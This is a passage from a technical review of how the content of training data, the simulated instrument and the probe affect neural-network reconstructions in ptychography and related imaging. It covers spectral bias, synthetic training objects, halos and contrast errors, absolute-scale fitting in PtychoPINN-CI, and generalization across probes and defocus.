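Here λ is the power of the pattern in the training data, σ² is the noise power and η is the learning rate. With a noise power of 1, a pattern of power 100 converges about 80 times as fast as one of power 0.25. Patterns with power far below the noise power all converge at about the same slow rate. The slowdown is steeper in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. In these models, a pattern with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn.

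How much of this applies to ptychography networks is uncertain. When Wang and Pehlevan trained convolutional U-Nets, a common design for image reconstruction, many patterns emerged at almost the same time. They attribute the difference to local convolution. PtychoPINN-torch is also convolutional, and its 2026 successor is a type of U-Net.

Spectral bias can usefully keep a network from fitting noise, but *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) calls it a hindrance in scientific work that needs fine-scale structure. Longer training reduces the effect of spectral bias, but not of a wrong training distribution, because it moves every gain towards its final value. If the training objects are too smooth, that final value is 0.2 instead of 0.8, and longer training moves the gain closer to 0.2.

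### Instruments that pass high frequencies weakly

Some detail never reaches the network. If an instrument multiplies the object at frequency ν by a factor T(ν) before noise enters, the best linear reconstruction returns this fraction of the detail:

T² · S / (T² · S + N)

With an object power of 4 and a noise power of 1, the fraction is 0.8 for T = 1, 0.5 for T = 0.5 and 0.04 for T = 0.1. These figures hold for perfect training data, so only a better measurement, for example one with more light, can raise them.

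In a diffraction pattern, the high frequencies lie far from the centre, where few photons arrive. Ye, Wang and Lun (2022), in *SiSPRNet*, tested how much of this outer region a network can use. They simulated patterns of 762 × 762 pixels as a 12-bit camera would record them, in whole numbers from 0 to 4,095. They gave the network only a central square of each pattern and varied the square's size. Performance rose steadily up to 128 × 128 pixels, improved slightly at 256 × 256 and did not improve at 512 × 512. The added values were very small, and the team thinks most had probably rounded to zero. The test used photographs of faces, so a specimen with more fine structure might put more signal in the outer region.

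Weak signals and smooth training objects often occur together. *Learning to Synthesize* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a "double penalty" in experiments with a defocused camera. The camera's optics transmit high frequencies at full strength but scramble them with a rapidly oscillating factor, so recovering them is more sensitive to noise. The training photographs also contain little high-frequency content, and both effects lower the gain at the same frequencies.

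### Four generators compared

In 2025, Vong and colleagues trained a separate network on each of their four kinds of object, which have different power spectra. The simplest comparison is on IC2, the large circuit board, which has features of many sizes, including very fine ones.

| Training objects | Frequency content | Results on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Dead leaves | Includes high frequencies | Fine phase detail on IC2; best phase contrast on the FLY1 test pattern |
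| Polygons | Broad coverage, with thin lines and rounded edges | Fine phase detail on IC2; finest detail at the centre of the FLY1 spokes |
| Blurred white noise | Mostly low and middle frequencies | Fine phase detail on IC2; best result on the tungsten pattern, W |
| Simplex noise | Low frequencies only | Coarse, periodic patterns on IC2 |

The Wiener filter predicts the failure of simplex noise as training data. The finest structure in simplex noise repeats about every 13 pixels, so its power at higher frequencies is close to zero, and the learned gain at those frequencies should be too. The network's output on IC2 contained grid points with the same 13-pixel period.

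Which of the other three works best depends on the specimen. Blurred white noise did best on W, whose power spectrum resembles that of the noise, although polygons cover a broader range of frequencies. On the LFP catalyst particle, polygons and blurred white noise gave better phase images, but dead leaves best captured the relation between amplitude and phase. Once recipes contain enough high-frequency power, which one works best depends on other properties of the objects.

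The network trained on simplex noise did better than the Wiener filter predicts in one respect. On the test pattern TP2 it reconstructed sharp lines, and on the nanoparticles it reconstructed small round features, although simplex noise contains neither. Vong and colleagues explain this by the probe. Multiplying the object by the probe creates new frequencies in the exit wave:

cos(2πax) · cos(2πbx) = ½ cos(2π(a − b)x) + ½ cos(2π(a + b)x)

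Suppose the object varies at 0.08 cycles per pixel, about the limit of simplex noise, and the probe has structure at 0.20. The exit wave then has components at 0.12 and 0.28 cycles per pixel. Real X-ray probes contain a lot of fine structure, so even smooth objects produce training patterns with signal far from the centre. The network learns to interpret that part of the pattern and can apply this to real specimens, but only if the real probe is close to the one used in training. However, the same network failed to recover the fine detail of the circuit board.

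Vong and colleagues (2026) still require synthetic objects to span a broad range of spatial frequencies, but suggest that the objects' shapes matter less. They compared dead-leaves patterns with filtered white noise, giving both the same realistic combinations of amplitude and phase. The reconstructions were hard to distinguish quantitatively, and the researchers leave open which properties of the objects matter most.

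Shape and texture matter in photography. Dead leaves images made of plain discs have nearly the same power spectrum as photographs, so a linear network should perform about equally well trained on either. But Achddou and colleagues report that networks trained on dead leaves restored photographs clearly less well than networks trained on photographs. Each disc has a uniform colour, whereas most real surfaces have texture. When the training images contain only flat surfaces, faint variation within a surface is almost always noise, so the network does best by removing it. The power spectrum does not capture this difference in texture, because sharp edges and fine texture can contribute the same power at the same frequency.

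Achddou and colleagues therefore added irregular shapes, repeating and random textures, and blur from limited depth of field. With these additions, the average denoising gap shrank to 0.72 decibels, meaning the mean squared error was about 18% higher than with real training photographs.

### When synthetic data adds detail

Real training data can also lack high frequencies, in which case synthetic data may give the sharper result. In the 2025 ptychography study, Vong and colleagues trained one network on real diffraction patterns of TP2, a test pattern with long, straight edges, and another on synthetic dead-leaves images illuminated by the probe from the same experiment. They then tested both networks on IC2, which was in neither training set.

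The team scored the outputs by the area under the Fourier ring correlation (FRC) curve, which measures agreement with the reference reconstruction across spatial frequencies. On IC2, the network trained on synthetic data scored 0.56 and the one trained on real data scored 0.51. Enlarged sections of the circuit board showed the difference clearly. A third network did almost exactly as well as the one trained on synthetic data, even though it was trained on the same IC2 measurements used for testing.

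Vong and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the limited variety of objects in TP2. In terms of the Wiener filter, the real training data had too little power at the frequencies that matter for a circuit board. The nanoparticle data supports this explanation. NCM contains mostly low frequencies, and the two networks performed about equally well on it.

The amount of data is another possible explanation, since the synthetic set had 28,000 patterns and TP2 has 7,709. However, IC2 has only 9,436, and the network trained on it matched the one trained on synthetic data. This suggests that the content of the training objects mattered more than the number of patterns, although the IC2 network was reconstructing a specimen from its training data.

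The synthetic network recovered more detail even on TP2 itself. The fine hatch lines across the main spokes of the test pattern appeared in its output but were nearly invisible in the output of the network trained on TP2. A network can therefore learn to suppress a feature that is present in its training set, if the feature carries little of the total power. The synthetic network's sharper detail came with halos and reduced contrast, and the network trained on real data reproduced the phase values of TP2 more accurately.

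Training on synthetic data also gave a better reconstruction for the X-ray laser data. This is weaker evidence about fine detail, because the source was unstable and the team had to discard some of the real patterns. That left gaps in the scan, whereas the simulated training data had no such faults.

The 2026 study again found sharper results with synthetic data. Vong and colleagues improved their network in several steps, training on experimental data until the last step, when they switched to synthetic data alone. The final network reproduced fine features of the nanoparticles and faint textures in LFP that also appear in the reference reconstructions. On NS, a new dataset of only 960 patterns, it was the only version to produce adequate amplitude images, although its phase images were still less sharp than the reference. An earlier network trained on synthetic data had not reached comparable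 quality on LFP, so the improvement came from the data and the new design together.

### Reweighting frequencies in training

One remedy for training objects with too little power at high frequencies is to add more. Li and Barbastathis tested this on an optical bench with a programmable display and a defocused camera, much like the one in the ImageNet and MNIST experiment. Their network also trained on real measurements, so an inaccurate simulation could not have caused any loss of detail.

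Li and Barbastathis measured resolution with pairs of dots between 2 and 21 pixels apart. After training on 10,000 ordinary photographs, the network could separate dots 6 pixels apart but not 5, although the display could show detail as fine as a single pixel. They then filtered the training photographs, multiplying the amplitude at each spatial frequency ν by ν. This cancels the 1/ν² decline in power and flattens the spectrum. They recorded new measurements of the filtered photographs and trained a new network on them. This network could separate dots just 3 pixels apart, even though the test patterns were unfiltered.

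The Wiener filter also predicts that filtering the training images amplifies noise. In the earlier example with photographs, this filtering raises the training power at frequency 20 from 0.25 to 100 and the Wiener filter's gain from 0.2 to 0.99, so almost all the noise at that frequency gets through. Li and Barbastathis did find amplified noise in their reconstructions, most of all near edges. Every training image had exaggerated edges, so the network learned to exaggerate them.

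Li and Barbastathis also applied the filter to the output of the original network, but this did not restore the missing detail. The original network must have discarded the detail altogether. A linear filter with a gain of 0.2 would only have shrunk it, and multiplying by 5 would have brought it back along with the noise. They suggest that nonlinear training lets common frequencies overshadow rare ones by more than their share of the power would justify.

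In *Learning to Synthesize*, Deng and colleagues tried to keep the resolution without the artefacts by splitting the work among three networks:

1. The first network trains on ordinary photographs and learns to reconstruct coarse structure well.
2. The second receives the same measurements, but its target is a filtered photograph with stronger high frequencies. In the 2018 method, the measurements also came from filtered photographs. Here the network trains on measurements like those it will receive in use.
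3. The third network takes both outputs and learns to combine them into the original, unfiltered photograph. This gives it a chance to correct the exaggerated edges and noise of the second.

The team tested the method in very low light, with about one or ten photons per pixel. To make the task easier, they first ran a single step of a conventional algorithm on each measurement and gave the networks the resulting rough image. With one photon per pixel, the average Pearson correlation with the true phase rose from 0.808 for the first network alone to 0.866 for the combined output. With ten photons, it rose from 0.880 to 0.899. These scores are a weak measure of fine detail because coarse structure dominates the correlation, so the power spectra are more direct evidence. The first network's output lacked high frequencies and the second's lacked low ones, while the combined output recovered most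 of both, with a small loss at the highest frequencies.

The filter's strength did not need careful tuning. The team multiplied the amplitudes by ν raised to various powers, and exponents from about 0.6 to 1.4 worked about equally well. Much weaker filters made the second network largely redundant, and much stronger ones made its output mostly artefacts, so in both cases the combination did little better than the first network alone.

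A larger network is not a substitute for this procedure. Deng and colleagues gave a single network as much capacity as the three combined and trained it on unfiltered photographs, but it did not match the three networks' result.

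## Altered contrast and wrong absolute scale

In the 2025 ptychography study, networks trained on synthetic data recovered fine detail but often gave it the wrong values. Vong and colleagues found halos at the edges of test pattern TP2 in both the amplitude and phase images, and too little contrast between the pattern and its background. Their networks, including those trained on real data, also overestimated amplitudes.

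Halos, compressed contrast and a wrong overall scale are separate errors with separate remedies. Take the inked glass slide again, where clear glass has an amplitude of 1.0 and ink 0.7. Faulty reconstructions might give these values:

| Reconstruction | Glass far from the ink | Glass beside the ink | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Compressed contrast | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Halo | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
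| Wrong scale | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

In this example, halving every value corrects the wrong scale. Doubling every value and then subtracting 1 corrects the compressed contrast. The halo is harder to remove because it depends on position. A formula that removed it using only pixel values would also flatten any real feature with a value of 1.1.

Halos also occur in optical microscopes, without any neural network. *High-resolution label-free imaging of tissue morphology with confocal phase microscopy* (2020) describes them as dark rings around structures, and a related error, shade-off, as reduced phase in a structure's centre. *Quantitative phase microscopies* (2024) reports that, in one type of microscope, both errors appear when the optics treat the object's lowest spatial frequencies as part of the background light, and that they are worst for large objects.

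A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose an instrument subtracts from each pixel half the average of the ten pixels around it. A stripe 20 pixels wide, with value 1 on a background of 0, then has a value of 0.5 at its centre and about −0.25 just outside its edges. If the stripe is only two pixels wide, it keeps a value of 0.9. Halos in a network's output can also have other causes, and Vong and colleagues trace theirs to the values of the training objects.

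### Comparisons with networks trained on real data

Vong and colleagues trained one network on real data to match reference objects pixel by pixel. It lost most of the fine detail in NCM but gave the most accurate contrast between the nanoparticles and their background. The team concluded that synthetic data had probably biased the other networks, but the difference in loss could also explain the result. The network trained on real data still exaggerated the contrast between regions of the circuit board IC2.

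Real training data doesn't guarantee correct contrast on a new specimen either. With the same loss, the network trained on synthetic data reproduced the range of amplitudes and phases on IC2 better than the one trained on real patterns from TP2.

In the electron microscopy study *Real-Time Atomic-Resolution Electron Phase Imaging without Probe Calibration via Ptychography-Supervised Learning*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on reference reconstructions of gold-palladium nanoparticles. They then applied it to boron nitride measured on a different microscope, where it showed the atoms more clearly than DPI, an existing network whose images were smoother and had weaker atomic contrast. They interpret this as evidence that networks trained on simulations or for a single probe can be less stable on new experimental data. But the two networks differ in more than their training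 data, so the result does not show how much of the lost contrast comes from training on simulations.

### A controlled comparison in brain imaging

Magnetic resonance imaging provides a cleaner test. Quantitative susceptibility mapping estimates how strongly each part of the brain becomes magnetised in the scanner. The forward model multiplies the susceptibility map, at each spatial frequency k, by

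d(k) = 1/3 − k_z² / |k|²

where k_z is the component of k along the scanner's magnetic field. This factor is zero on a cone of frequencies, so the measurement contains no information there and a network has to fill the gap from what it learned in training.

In *xQSM*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network design on two sets of objects. One set contained simple shapes such as spheres and rectangles, and the other pieces of susceptibility maps from 90 healthy people. Each set had 15,000 examples. The team used the same forward model to compute the measurements and the same squared-error loss for training, so only the objects differed.

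On real scans of five people, the network trained on shapes underestimated the susceptibility of the deep grey matter by 14.6% on average, compared with a reference that combines scans from several head positions. The deep grey matter is a group of iron-rich regions with unusually high susceptibility. The network trained on brain maps showed no significant underestimation. On an artificial test object made of ellipsoids, however, the network trained on shapes was more accurate. Simple shapes resemble ellipsoids more closely than brain maps do, so the underestimation depends on how well the training objects match the object being scanned.

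The size of the error also depends on the network. A more conventional design trained on the same shapes underestimated the deep grey matter by 26.5%. A standard algorithm that involves no training gave values 12.3% too low, so an error of 14.6% is not unusual in this field.

A network can also underestimate values outside its training range. Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring linearity of deep neural network trained QSM*, examined a network trained on the brains of healthy volunteers. In its training data, 98% of susceptibilities lay between −0.06 and 0.10 parts per million and none exceeded 0.61, while blood in a haemorrhage can reach about 1.4. For real haemorrhages, the slope of the network's values against those of a conventional algorithm was 0.68, where perfect agreement would give 1.

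They then enlarged the positive values in the training maps by factors of up to four, added copies with the signs reversed, and recomputed the measurements. Retraining on this wider range raised the slope to 1.05. In simulated haemorrhages, where the true value was known, the typical error fell from 0.36 to 0.04 parts per million.

The wider range did not ensure correct contrast everywhere. When Gao and colleagues tested the retrained network on a simulated brain scan, it underestimated the globus pallidus, a deep grey region, by 24.3%.

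### Amplitude and phase in real materials

A ptychography network has to recover two values at each point, and in a real specimen they are linked. X-rays passing through a uniform material of thickness t lose amplitude and gain phase together:

amplitude = exp(−2πβt/λ)

phase delay = 2πδt/λ

Here λ is the wavelength, and β and δ are the material's absorption and delay constants. If β is a tenth of δ, a thickness that delays the wave by 1 radian reduces its amplitude to 0.90, and one that delays it by 2 radians reduces it to 0.82. This material cannot delay the wave by 2 radians and leave its amplitude at 1.0, but a generator that draws delay and amplitude independently will often produce such combinations.

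The same link appears when the object's complex value is split into a real part, amplitude × cos(phase), and an imaginary part, amplitude × sin(phase). On a plot of one part against the other, a specimen's pixels fall in a few clusters or along curves, and most of the plane is empty.

### Four sets of training objects

In 2026, Vong and colleagues tested whether more realistic combinations of values would restore the lost contrast. They counted how often each combination of real and imaginary parts occurred in a conventional reconstruction of TP2. They then normalised the resulting two-dimensional histogram and used joint sampling to create new synthetic objects, drawing both parts of each value together from the histogram.

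They compared four sets of objects by training a network on each and reconstructing the real TP2 data:

| Shapes | Values | Result on TP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead leaves | Original 2025 recipe | Halos at edges, weak background phase contrast |
| Dead leaves | Real and imaginary parts drawn independently and evenly from −1 to 1 | Very little phase contrast |
| Dead leaves | Drawn jointly from the TP2 reconstruction | Background contrast and phase texture closer to the reference |
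| Filtered white noise | Drawn jointly from the TP2 reconstruction | Much the same as dead leaves with joint values |

The second and third sets give the fairest comparison because their shapes follow the same size distribution and the network is the same. Changing only the values brought back the background.

Vong and colleagues argue that independent values fail because, without a link between the real and imaginary parts, the network lowers its average loss by giving nearly the same output everywhere. The output values did form narrow peaks on the plot. The network's actual loss compares diffraction patterns, but an example with squared error illustrates how this could happen. Suppose the measurement determines the real part at some point but barely constrains the imaginary part. If the two parts have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, the real part explains 81% of the variance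 of the imaginary part. If they are independent, it explains none, and the best guess for the imaginary part is the training mean at every pixel.

The second set has unrealistic values as well as independent parts. Of the values drawn evenly from that square, 38% have an amplitude below 0.7 and 21% have an amplitude above 1, which would require the specimen to amplify the beam. Only 40% fall in the range from 0.7 to 1.0 that the team had chosen in 2025 to imitate real specimens. The experiment therefore shows that realistic values matter, but not how much of the benefit comes from the link between the parts. A fifth set, with each part drawn independently from its own distribution in TP2, would isolate that effect.

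It is also unclear how the original recipe assigned amplitude and phase. Vong and colleagues described using random refractive indices in 2025, which would link each shape's amplitude to its phase. The 2026 paper repeats this description in one place but elsewhere describes the two as drawn independently. If the first description is correct, the original objects already had linked values, and the halos came from unrealistic links rather than missing ones. For example, the recipe stretched every object's phases to cover the full range from −π to π, which few real specimens do.

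The network trained on the original recipe was the older PtychoPINN-torch, while the other three were versions of its successor, PtychoPINN-CI (for "contrast invariant"). The older network could therefore have caused the halos. Vong and colleagues report that the artefacts persisted when they trained the new network on the original objects, though they show no images from this test. This result would be expected if the training values are at fault, since both networks learned from the same unrealistic combinations.

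Joint sampling also explains why dead leaves and filtered noise gave such similar results. Dead leaves are overlapping polygons and filtered noise forms smooth blobs, but in this test their values came from the same histogram, so both networks learned which amplitude goes with which phase. Both kinds of object also covered a broad range of spatial frequencies.

A realistic histogram is not enough, because the network processes only a small window of the object at a time. If the phase varies slowly, each window contains a narrow range of values even when the whole object has the right distribution. Vong and colleagues therefore recommend placing many regions with very different phases inside every window, and built this property into the filtered noise.

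### Why the overall scale is ambiguous

Even with realistic training values, the absolute scale remains partly unresolved because of an ambiguity in ptychography itself. The diffraction pattern depends only on the product of object and probe, so an object amplitude of 0.8 under a probe amplitude of 0.5 gives the same pattern as 1.6 under 0.25. *Blind Ptychography* (Fannjiang and Chen, 2018) states that when both object and probe are unknown, multiplying the object by any positive number c and dividing the probe by c leaves all the data unchanged. More overlap between scan positions doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the same c applies at every position. *The Numerics of Phase Retrieval* (2020) lists the same ambiguity and notes that it disappears when the probe is known.

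Vong and colleagues had a known probe in 2025, but their network, PtychoPINN-torch, could not use it to correct the scale on new data. The network rescales every measurement to a standard brightness before processing it, which makes the network insensitive to the number of photons. It then has to convert its output back to physical units, using a conversion that it learned in training and that stayed fixed afterwards. When a new dataset needed a different conversion, the amplitudes came out too high or too low.

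The team had removed the upper bound on the amplitude output because this gave better results on unfamiliar datasets, so the network could output amplitudes far above 1. Their main score, the Fourier ring correlation, is relatively insensitive to scale, so it did little to reveal the error.

A wrong scale also harms training, because it distorts both the expected count and the weight that the loss gives to deviations from it. Since the loss assumes Poisson noise, a prediction of 400 photons at a pixel where the true mean is 100 implies a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10.

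### Fitting the scale to each dataset

PtychoPINN-CI corrects the scale after training by separating the pattern of the object from its size:

1. The network produces two images, a and b, with values between −1 and 1. They give the shapes of the object's real and imaginary parts, while two unknown numbers, s₁ and s₂, give their sizes. The object is O = s₁a + i·s₂b.
2. A program multiplies each part by the known probe P and takes the Fourier transform, which gives Ψₐ = FT(P·a) and Ψ_b = FT(i·P·b). Both operations are linear, so the wave at the detector is s₁Ψₐ + s₂Ψ_b.
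3. Squaring the magnitude gives the predicted intensity at each detector pixel:

   I = s₁²A + 2s₁s₂B + s₂²C

Here A = |Ψₐ|², C = |Ψ_b|², and B is the real part of Ψₐ*·Ψ_b, where the star marks the complex conjugate. All three are known once the network has produced its images.
4. With the network's weights frozen, a solver finds the s₁ and s₂ that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured intensities.

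Three noiseless pixels are enough to show how the fit works:

| Pixel | A | B | C | Measured intensity | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | s₁² = 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | s₂² = 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 19 | s₁² + s₁s₂ + s₂² = 19 |

The first two pixels give the sizes of s₁ and s₂ as 2 and 3 but don't determine their signs. In the third, 4 + s₁s₂ + 9 = 19, so s₁s₂ = 6 and the signs must be equal. The solution is either s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3, or s₁ = −2 and s₂ = −3. Reversing both signs shifts the phase of the whole object by half a cycle, which no detector can register, so the two solutions describe the same specimen.

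Because real data contains noise, no pair of numbers fits every pixel exactly, but the NCM dataset's 2,466 patterns of 4,096 pixels each give about ten million equations for only two unknowns. Vong and colleagues found that fitting one pair per dataset, rather than one per pattern, worked well and preserved the contrast across the specimen. The fit requires no retraining and takes negligible time.

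Having the network output real and imaginary parts keeps the problem simple. If it output amplitude and phase instead, a factor that scaled the phase would appear inside an exponential, and the intensity would no longer be a quadratic function of the unknowns.

The result is only as accurate as the assumed probe strength. Intensity grows with the square of the object's amplitude, so if the real beam delivers four times as many photons as the stored probe implies, the fit doubles the object's amplitudes. These amplitudes would be wrong even though the predicted patterns would match the measurements perfectly.

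### What scaling and sampling each corrected

Vong and colleagues tested the complete set of changes on five datasets from three instruments. The changes reduced the Fourier error, the mismatch between measured and predicted diffraction patterns, by up to a factor of five compared with PtychoPINN-torch. Every version with fitted scaling improved substantially, including those trained on real data, so they attribute the gain to scaling. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the fit minimises a similar mismatch. A lower Fourier error is therefore good evidence of correct scale but weak evidence of correct contrast.

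Together, the new output format and the fitted scale brought unphysical image amplitudes close to the reference. To separate the effects of the two changes, the team added the fit and an improved way of joining patches to the older amplitude-and-phase design. This also corrected the magnitudes, but the amplitude images stayed poor because that network had mainly learned the phase. Scaling can't restore detail that a network has missed. In LFP, a small feature missing from the older design's imaginary part appeared in both the real and imaginary parts of the new design's output.

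Unequal factors can change phase contrast somewhat. Suppose two pixels both have a = 0.9, but one has b = 0 and the other has b = 0.1. With equal factors, their phases differ by 6.3°. If s₂ is twice s₁, the difference grows to 12.5°. But the same two factors apply to the whole dataset, so they cannot remove a halo or restore a background that the network has merged with the pattern. Those errors changed when the training values changed.

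On the LFP catalyst particle, neither the new output format nor the fitted scale made much difference at first. The probe was very small, so most of each reconstructed patch received little light and contained mostly noise. PtychoPINN-torch took a plain average of overlapping patches, while PtychoPINN-CI weights them by the probe's intensity at each point. If one patch gives a value of 0.8 where the relative intensity is 0.9, and another gives 0.4 where it is 0.1, the plain average is 0.6 and the weighted average is 0.76. This weighting markedly improved the LFP images, so wrong values in a reconstruction can also come from how the program combines patches.

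### Remaining phase compression

PtychoPINN-CI still compresses phase differences. Vong and colleagues suggest this may be because the network, with 2.8 million adjustable values, is too small to represent all the combinations of amplitude and phase in real specimens, or because the synthetic data still lack some structure that real measurements have.

Synthetic data does not seem to fully explain the compressed phases. When Vong and colleagues compared output formats, they trained both networks on experimental data, and the new design still gave compressed phases for both LFP and the nanoparticles. They attribute this to the network's architecture, which passes each measurement through a narrow internal layer and so favours the most informative features over the full range of phases. A mismatch between training and test specimens could also have contributed. Network size alone is unlikely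 to determine image quality, since PtychoPINN-CI has 30% fewer adjustable parameters than PtychoPINN-torch and gives better images. The team expects larger designs such as vision transformers to reduce the compression, but has not tested this.

The compression limits how the images can be used. The team suggests using them as starting points for conventional algorithms, which could then skip the coarse early steps. The corrected amplitudes already help, but the phases may need further work before a network can fully replace those steps.

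### Sampling from a single specimen

Drawing all the training values from one real object could bias the network towards that object. The main test can't rule this out, because the training values and the test data both came from TP2. Although the network had never received the TP2 patterns, it had learned TP2's range of values.

Vong and colleagues reply that realistic links between amplitude and phase in the training data matter more than an exact match to the specimen under study. They tested this by applying one network, trained on dead leaves with TP2 values, to other datasets from the same instrument, including the nanoparticles and both circuit boards. The contrast artefacts were substantially weaker in every case. This is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond TP2, but they did not train a second network on values from another specimen, which would show how much the choice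 of specimen matters.

The test also covered only one probe. All the training patterns used the probe from TP2, and the beams in the other datasets were similar. Vong and colleagues state that the network remains specific to its probe. It should tolerate changes in the number of photons as long as the beam's shape does not change substantially.

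## Errors in the simulated instrument and noise

Realistic training objects cannot make up for errors in the simulated instrument. Unrealistic objects distort the prior, p(x), while an incorrect forward model or noise model distorts the likelihood, p(y | x). The network then learns to invert the simulated instrument rather than the real one, and it applies this inversion to every real measurement.

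An error in the simulated instrument affects the output differently from an error in the simulated objects. In the one-value example, the ideal network returned 0.5 + k · (y − 0.5). Suppose the real detector also adds a constant background of 0.1, which the simulation leaves out. The network cannot distinguish this background from a brighter object, so its output is too high by k × 0.1. For comparison, the table includes the error for an unusual specimen with a true value of 0.9 and no background.

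| Noise | Gain k | Error for the unusual specimen | Error from the missing background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | −0.015 | +0.096 |

Less noise in the measurements reduces the error from the objects but increases the error from the instrument, because the network's output then follows the measurement more closely, including the part that the simulation got wrong.

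### Symptoms of each error

| Error in the simulation | Typical symptom in the output |
|---|---|
| Too little blur | Soft edges and weak fine detail |
| Too much blur | Exaggerated edges with bright and dark rims |
| Wrong aberrations (lens errors, including defocus) | Light and dark reversed at some spatial frequencies |
| Wrong detector response | Wrong contrast or scale; flattened bright areas if the real detector saturates |
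| Missing background | Dark regions too bright; a colour cast in photographs |
| Missing drift | Skewed or smeared shapes; uneven phase in ptychography |
| Too little noise | Leftover grain |
| Too much noise | Lost fine detail, as with objects that are too smooth |
| Missing noise patterns | Stripes or blotches that look like real structure |

The error from simulating blur incorrectly depends on the transfer factor T(ν), the fraction of each spatial frequency ν that the instrument passes. When there is little noise, a trained network divides by the simulated factor, so detail appears at T_real / T_sim times its true strength. If the simulation passes half of some frequency and the real instrument passes a quarter, the detail appears at half its true strength, and if those fractions are swapped, it appears at twice its true strength.

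Aberrations can also change the sign of T. In the star test with the defocused camera, T first changed sign at about 3.25 cycles per millimetre for a distance of 150 millimetres. If the camera were 165 millimetres away, this would happen at 3.09. A network trained for 150 millimetres would then turn light features into dark ones between these two frequencies. The problem grows with frequency, and by 10 cycles per millimetre the real and simulated values of T have opposite signs almost everywhere.

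In ptychography, if drift moves the centre of a 64-pixel diffraction pattern by one detector pixel, the Fourier transform turns the shift into a phase ramp of one full cycle across the reconstructed patch. A network trained on centred patterns would return this ramp as part of the specimen. When the centre keeps moving during a scan, as it did at the X-ray laser, neighbouring patches have different ramps and do not match where they overlap.

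Including such faults in the simulation does not guarantee success on real data. In *Enhancing atomic-resolution in electron microscopy* (2025), Pinto-Huguet, Botifoll and colleagues trained a network to find the peaks that a crystal produces in an image's Fourier transform. They distorted simulated crystal images with random drift, blur, scanning errors and photon noise. The network reached 99.4% accuracy on simulated test data. On a real image of a tungsten disulphide layer, it detected the low-frequency peaks accurately but marked the higher-frequency ones with lower intensity. A single real image is not enough to determine which part of the simulation was responsible for the weaker high-frequency result.

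### Training with the wrong probe

In ptychography, the probe is part of the forward model, and a network trained with the wrong one can fail completely. Suppose a network has learned to invert patterns made by the probe P_train, and the real probe is P_real. The real exit wave is O · P_real. An ideal network would explain it as a different object under the training probe:

O′ = O · P_real / P_train

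Where the real probe is half as strong as the training probe, an object amplitude of 0.8 comes out as 0.4. The ratio of the two probes moves across the specimen with the beam, so the same point gets a different value at each scan position. Overlapping patches therefore don't match, and joining them produces a jumbled image.

Vong and colleagues tested this in 2025 with four dissimilar probes from three instruments, taken from the W, FLY1, IC2 and LFP datasets. They trained networks on synthetic objects under different sets of probes, keeping the total training data at 28,000 patterns, and then reconstructed the real measurements.

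| Probes in training | Patterns per probe | Result on real data |
|---|---|---|
| One other probe | 28,000 | Poor |
| One other probe and the test probe | 14,000 | About as good as the test probe alone |
| All four probes | 7,000 | Little further loss |
| Test probe alone | 28,000 | Baseline |

The synthetic objects came from the same kind of generator throughout, so the probe accounts for the failure and the recovery. Training on real data does not prevent the failure either, since a network trained on real TP2 measurements from the Velociprobe also did badly on W, which came from the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe. Transfer worked better between similar probes. The FLY1 and IC2 probes, both from the Velociprobe, share some phase structure, and networks trained on one scored relatively well on the other.

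Networks trained on two probes also did better than networks trained on 14,000 patterns from the test probe alone. Adding the second probe therefore helped, although it was of little use by itself. Vong and colleagues conclude that dissimilar probes share some information about how to invert a diffraction pattern.

The four-probe result is encouraging for laboratories with several instruments, since one small network can serve them all. It does not show that the network can handle a new beam, because every successful test used a probe from the training set. The scores can also miss errors in assumptions that the reference reconstructions share with the simulation, such as exact scan positions, because these errors could affect both the network and the reference.

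### Gradual changes in an electron microscope

The probe experiment mostly compared very different beams. Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2025), in *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM*, studied changes across a continuous range of sizes. They trained 12,224 networks on simulated electron microscope images of nanoparticles to mark the pixels that belong to a particle, a task called segmentation.

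A thin specimen mainly delays the electron wave, and a perfectly focused lens makes these delays almost invisible, as with the ridges of clear glass. Microscopists therefore use defocus and other aberrations to create contrast. Apart from a constant factor, the contrast transfer function is

T(ν) = A(ν) · E(ν) · sin χ(ν)

Here A is the aperture, which blocks the highest frequencies. The envelope E describes the gradual loss of fine detail, which in this study came only from a small spread in focus. The aberrations determine χ, a phase shift that varies with frequency.

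Rangel DaCosta and Scott derived two measures from this function. The first, ε, is the share of the available information that reaches the image. The second, σ, is the overlap between the transfer functions in training and testing:

ε = ∫ |T|² dν / ∫ E² dν

σ = ∫ |T_train| · |T_test| dν / ∫ |T_train|² dν

A simplified case with only two spatial frequencies and E = 1 shows how they behave:

| Transfer in training | Transfer in testing | ε in training | ε in testing | σ |
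|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 8 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.125 |

In the first row, both instruments pass the same amount of information but at different frequencies, so the overlap is low. The other two rows describe the same pair of instruments with the training and testing roles exchanged. The overlap is very high when the near-focus instrument is used for training and very low when it is used for testing.

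The first series of 3,520 networks varied only the defocus, from −25 to +25 nanometres in steps of 5. Networks did best on images with a defocus similar to that of their training data. They did almost as well when the defocus had the same size but the opposite sign, although reversing the sign can turn bright features dark. That fits the use of |T|, which ignores the sign.

The results around zero defocus were asymmetric, as the measures predict. Networks trained at zero defocus learned slowly and ended with a high loss, yet almost all of them did better at other settings than at their own. Networks trained at other settings usually did worst at zero. Much of the apparent improvement from training near focus comes from testing on easier images, so it is not necessarily a good strategy.

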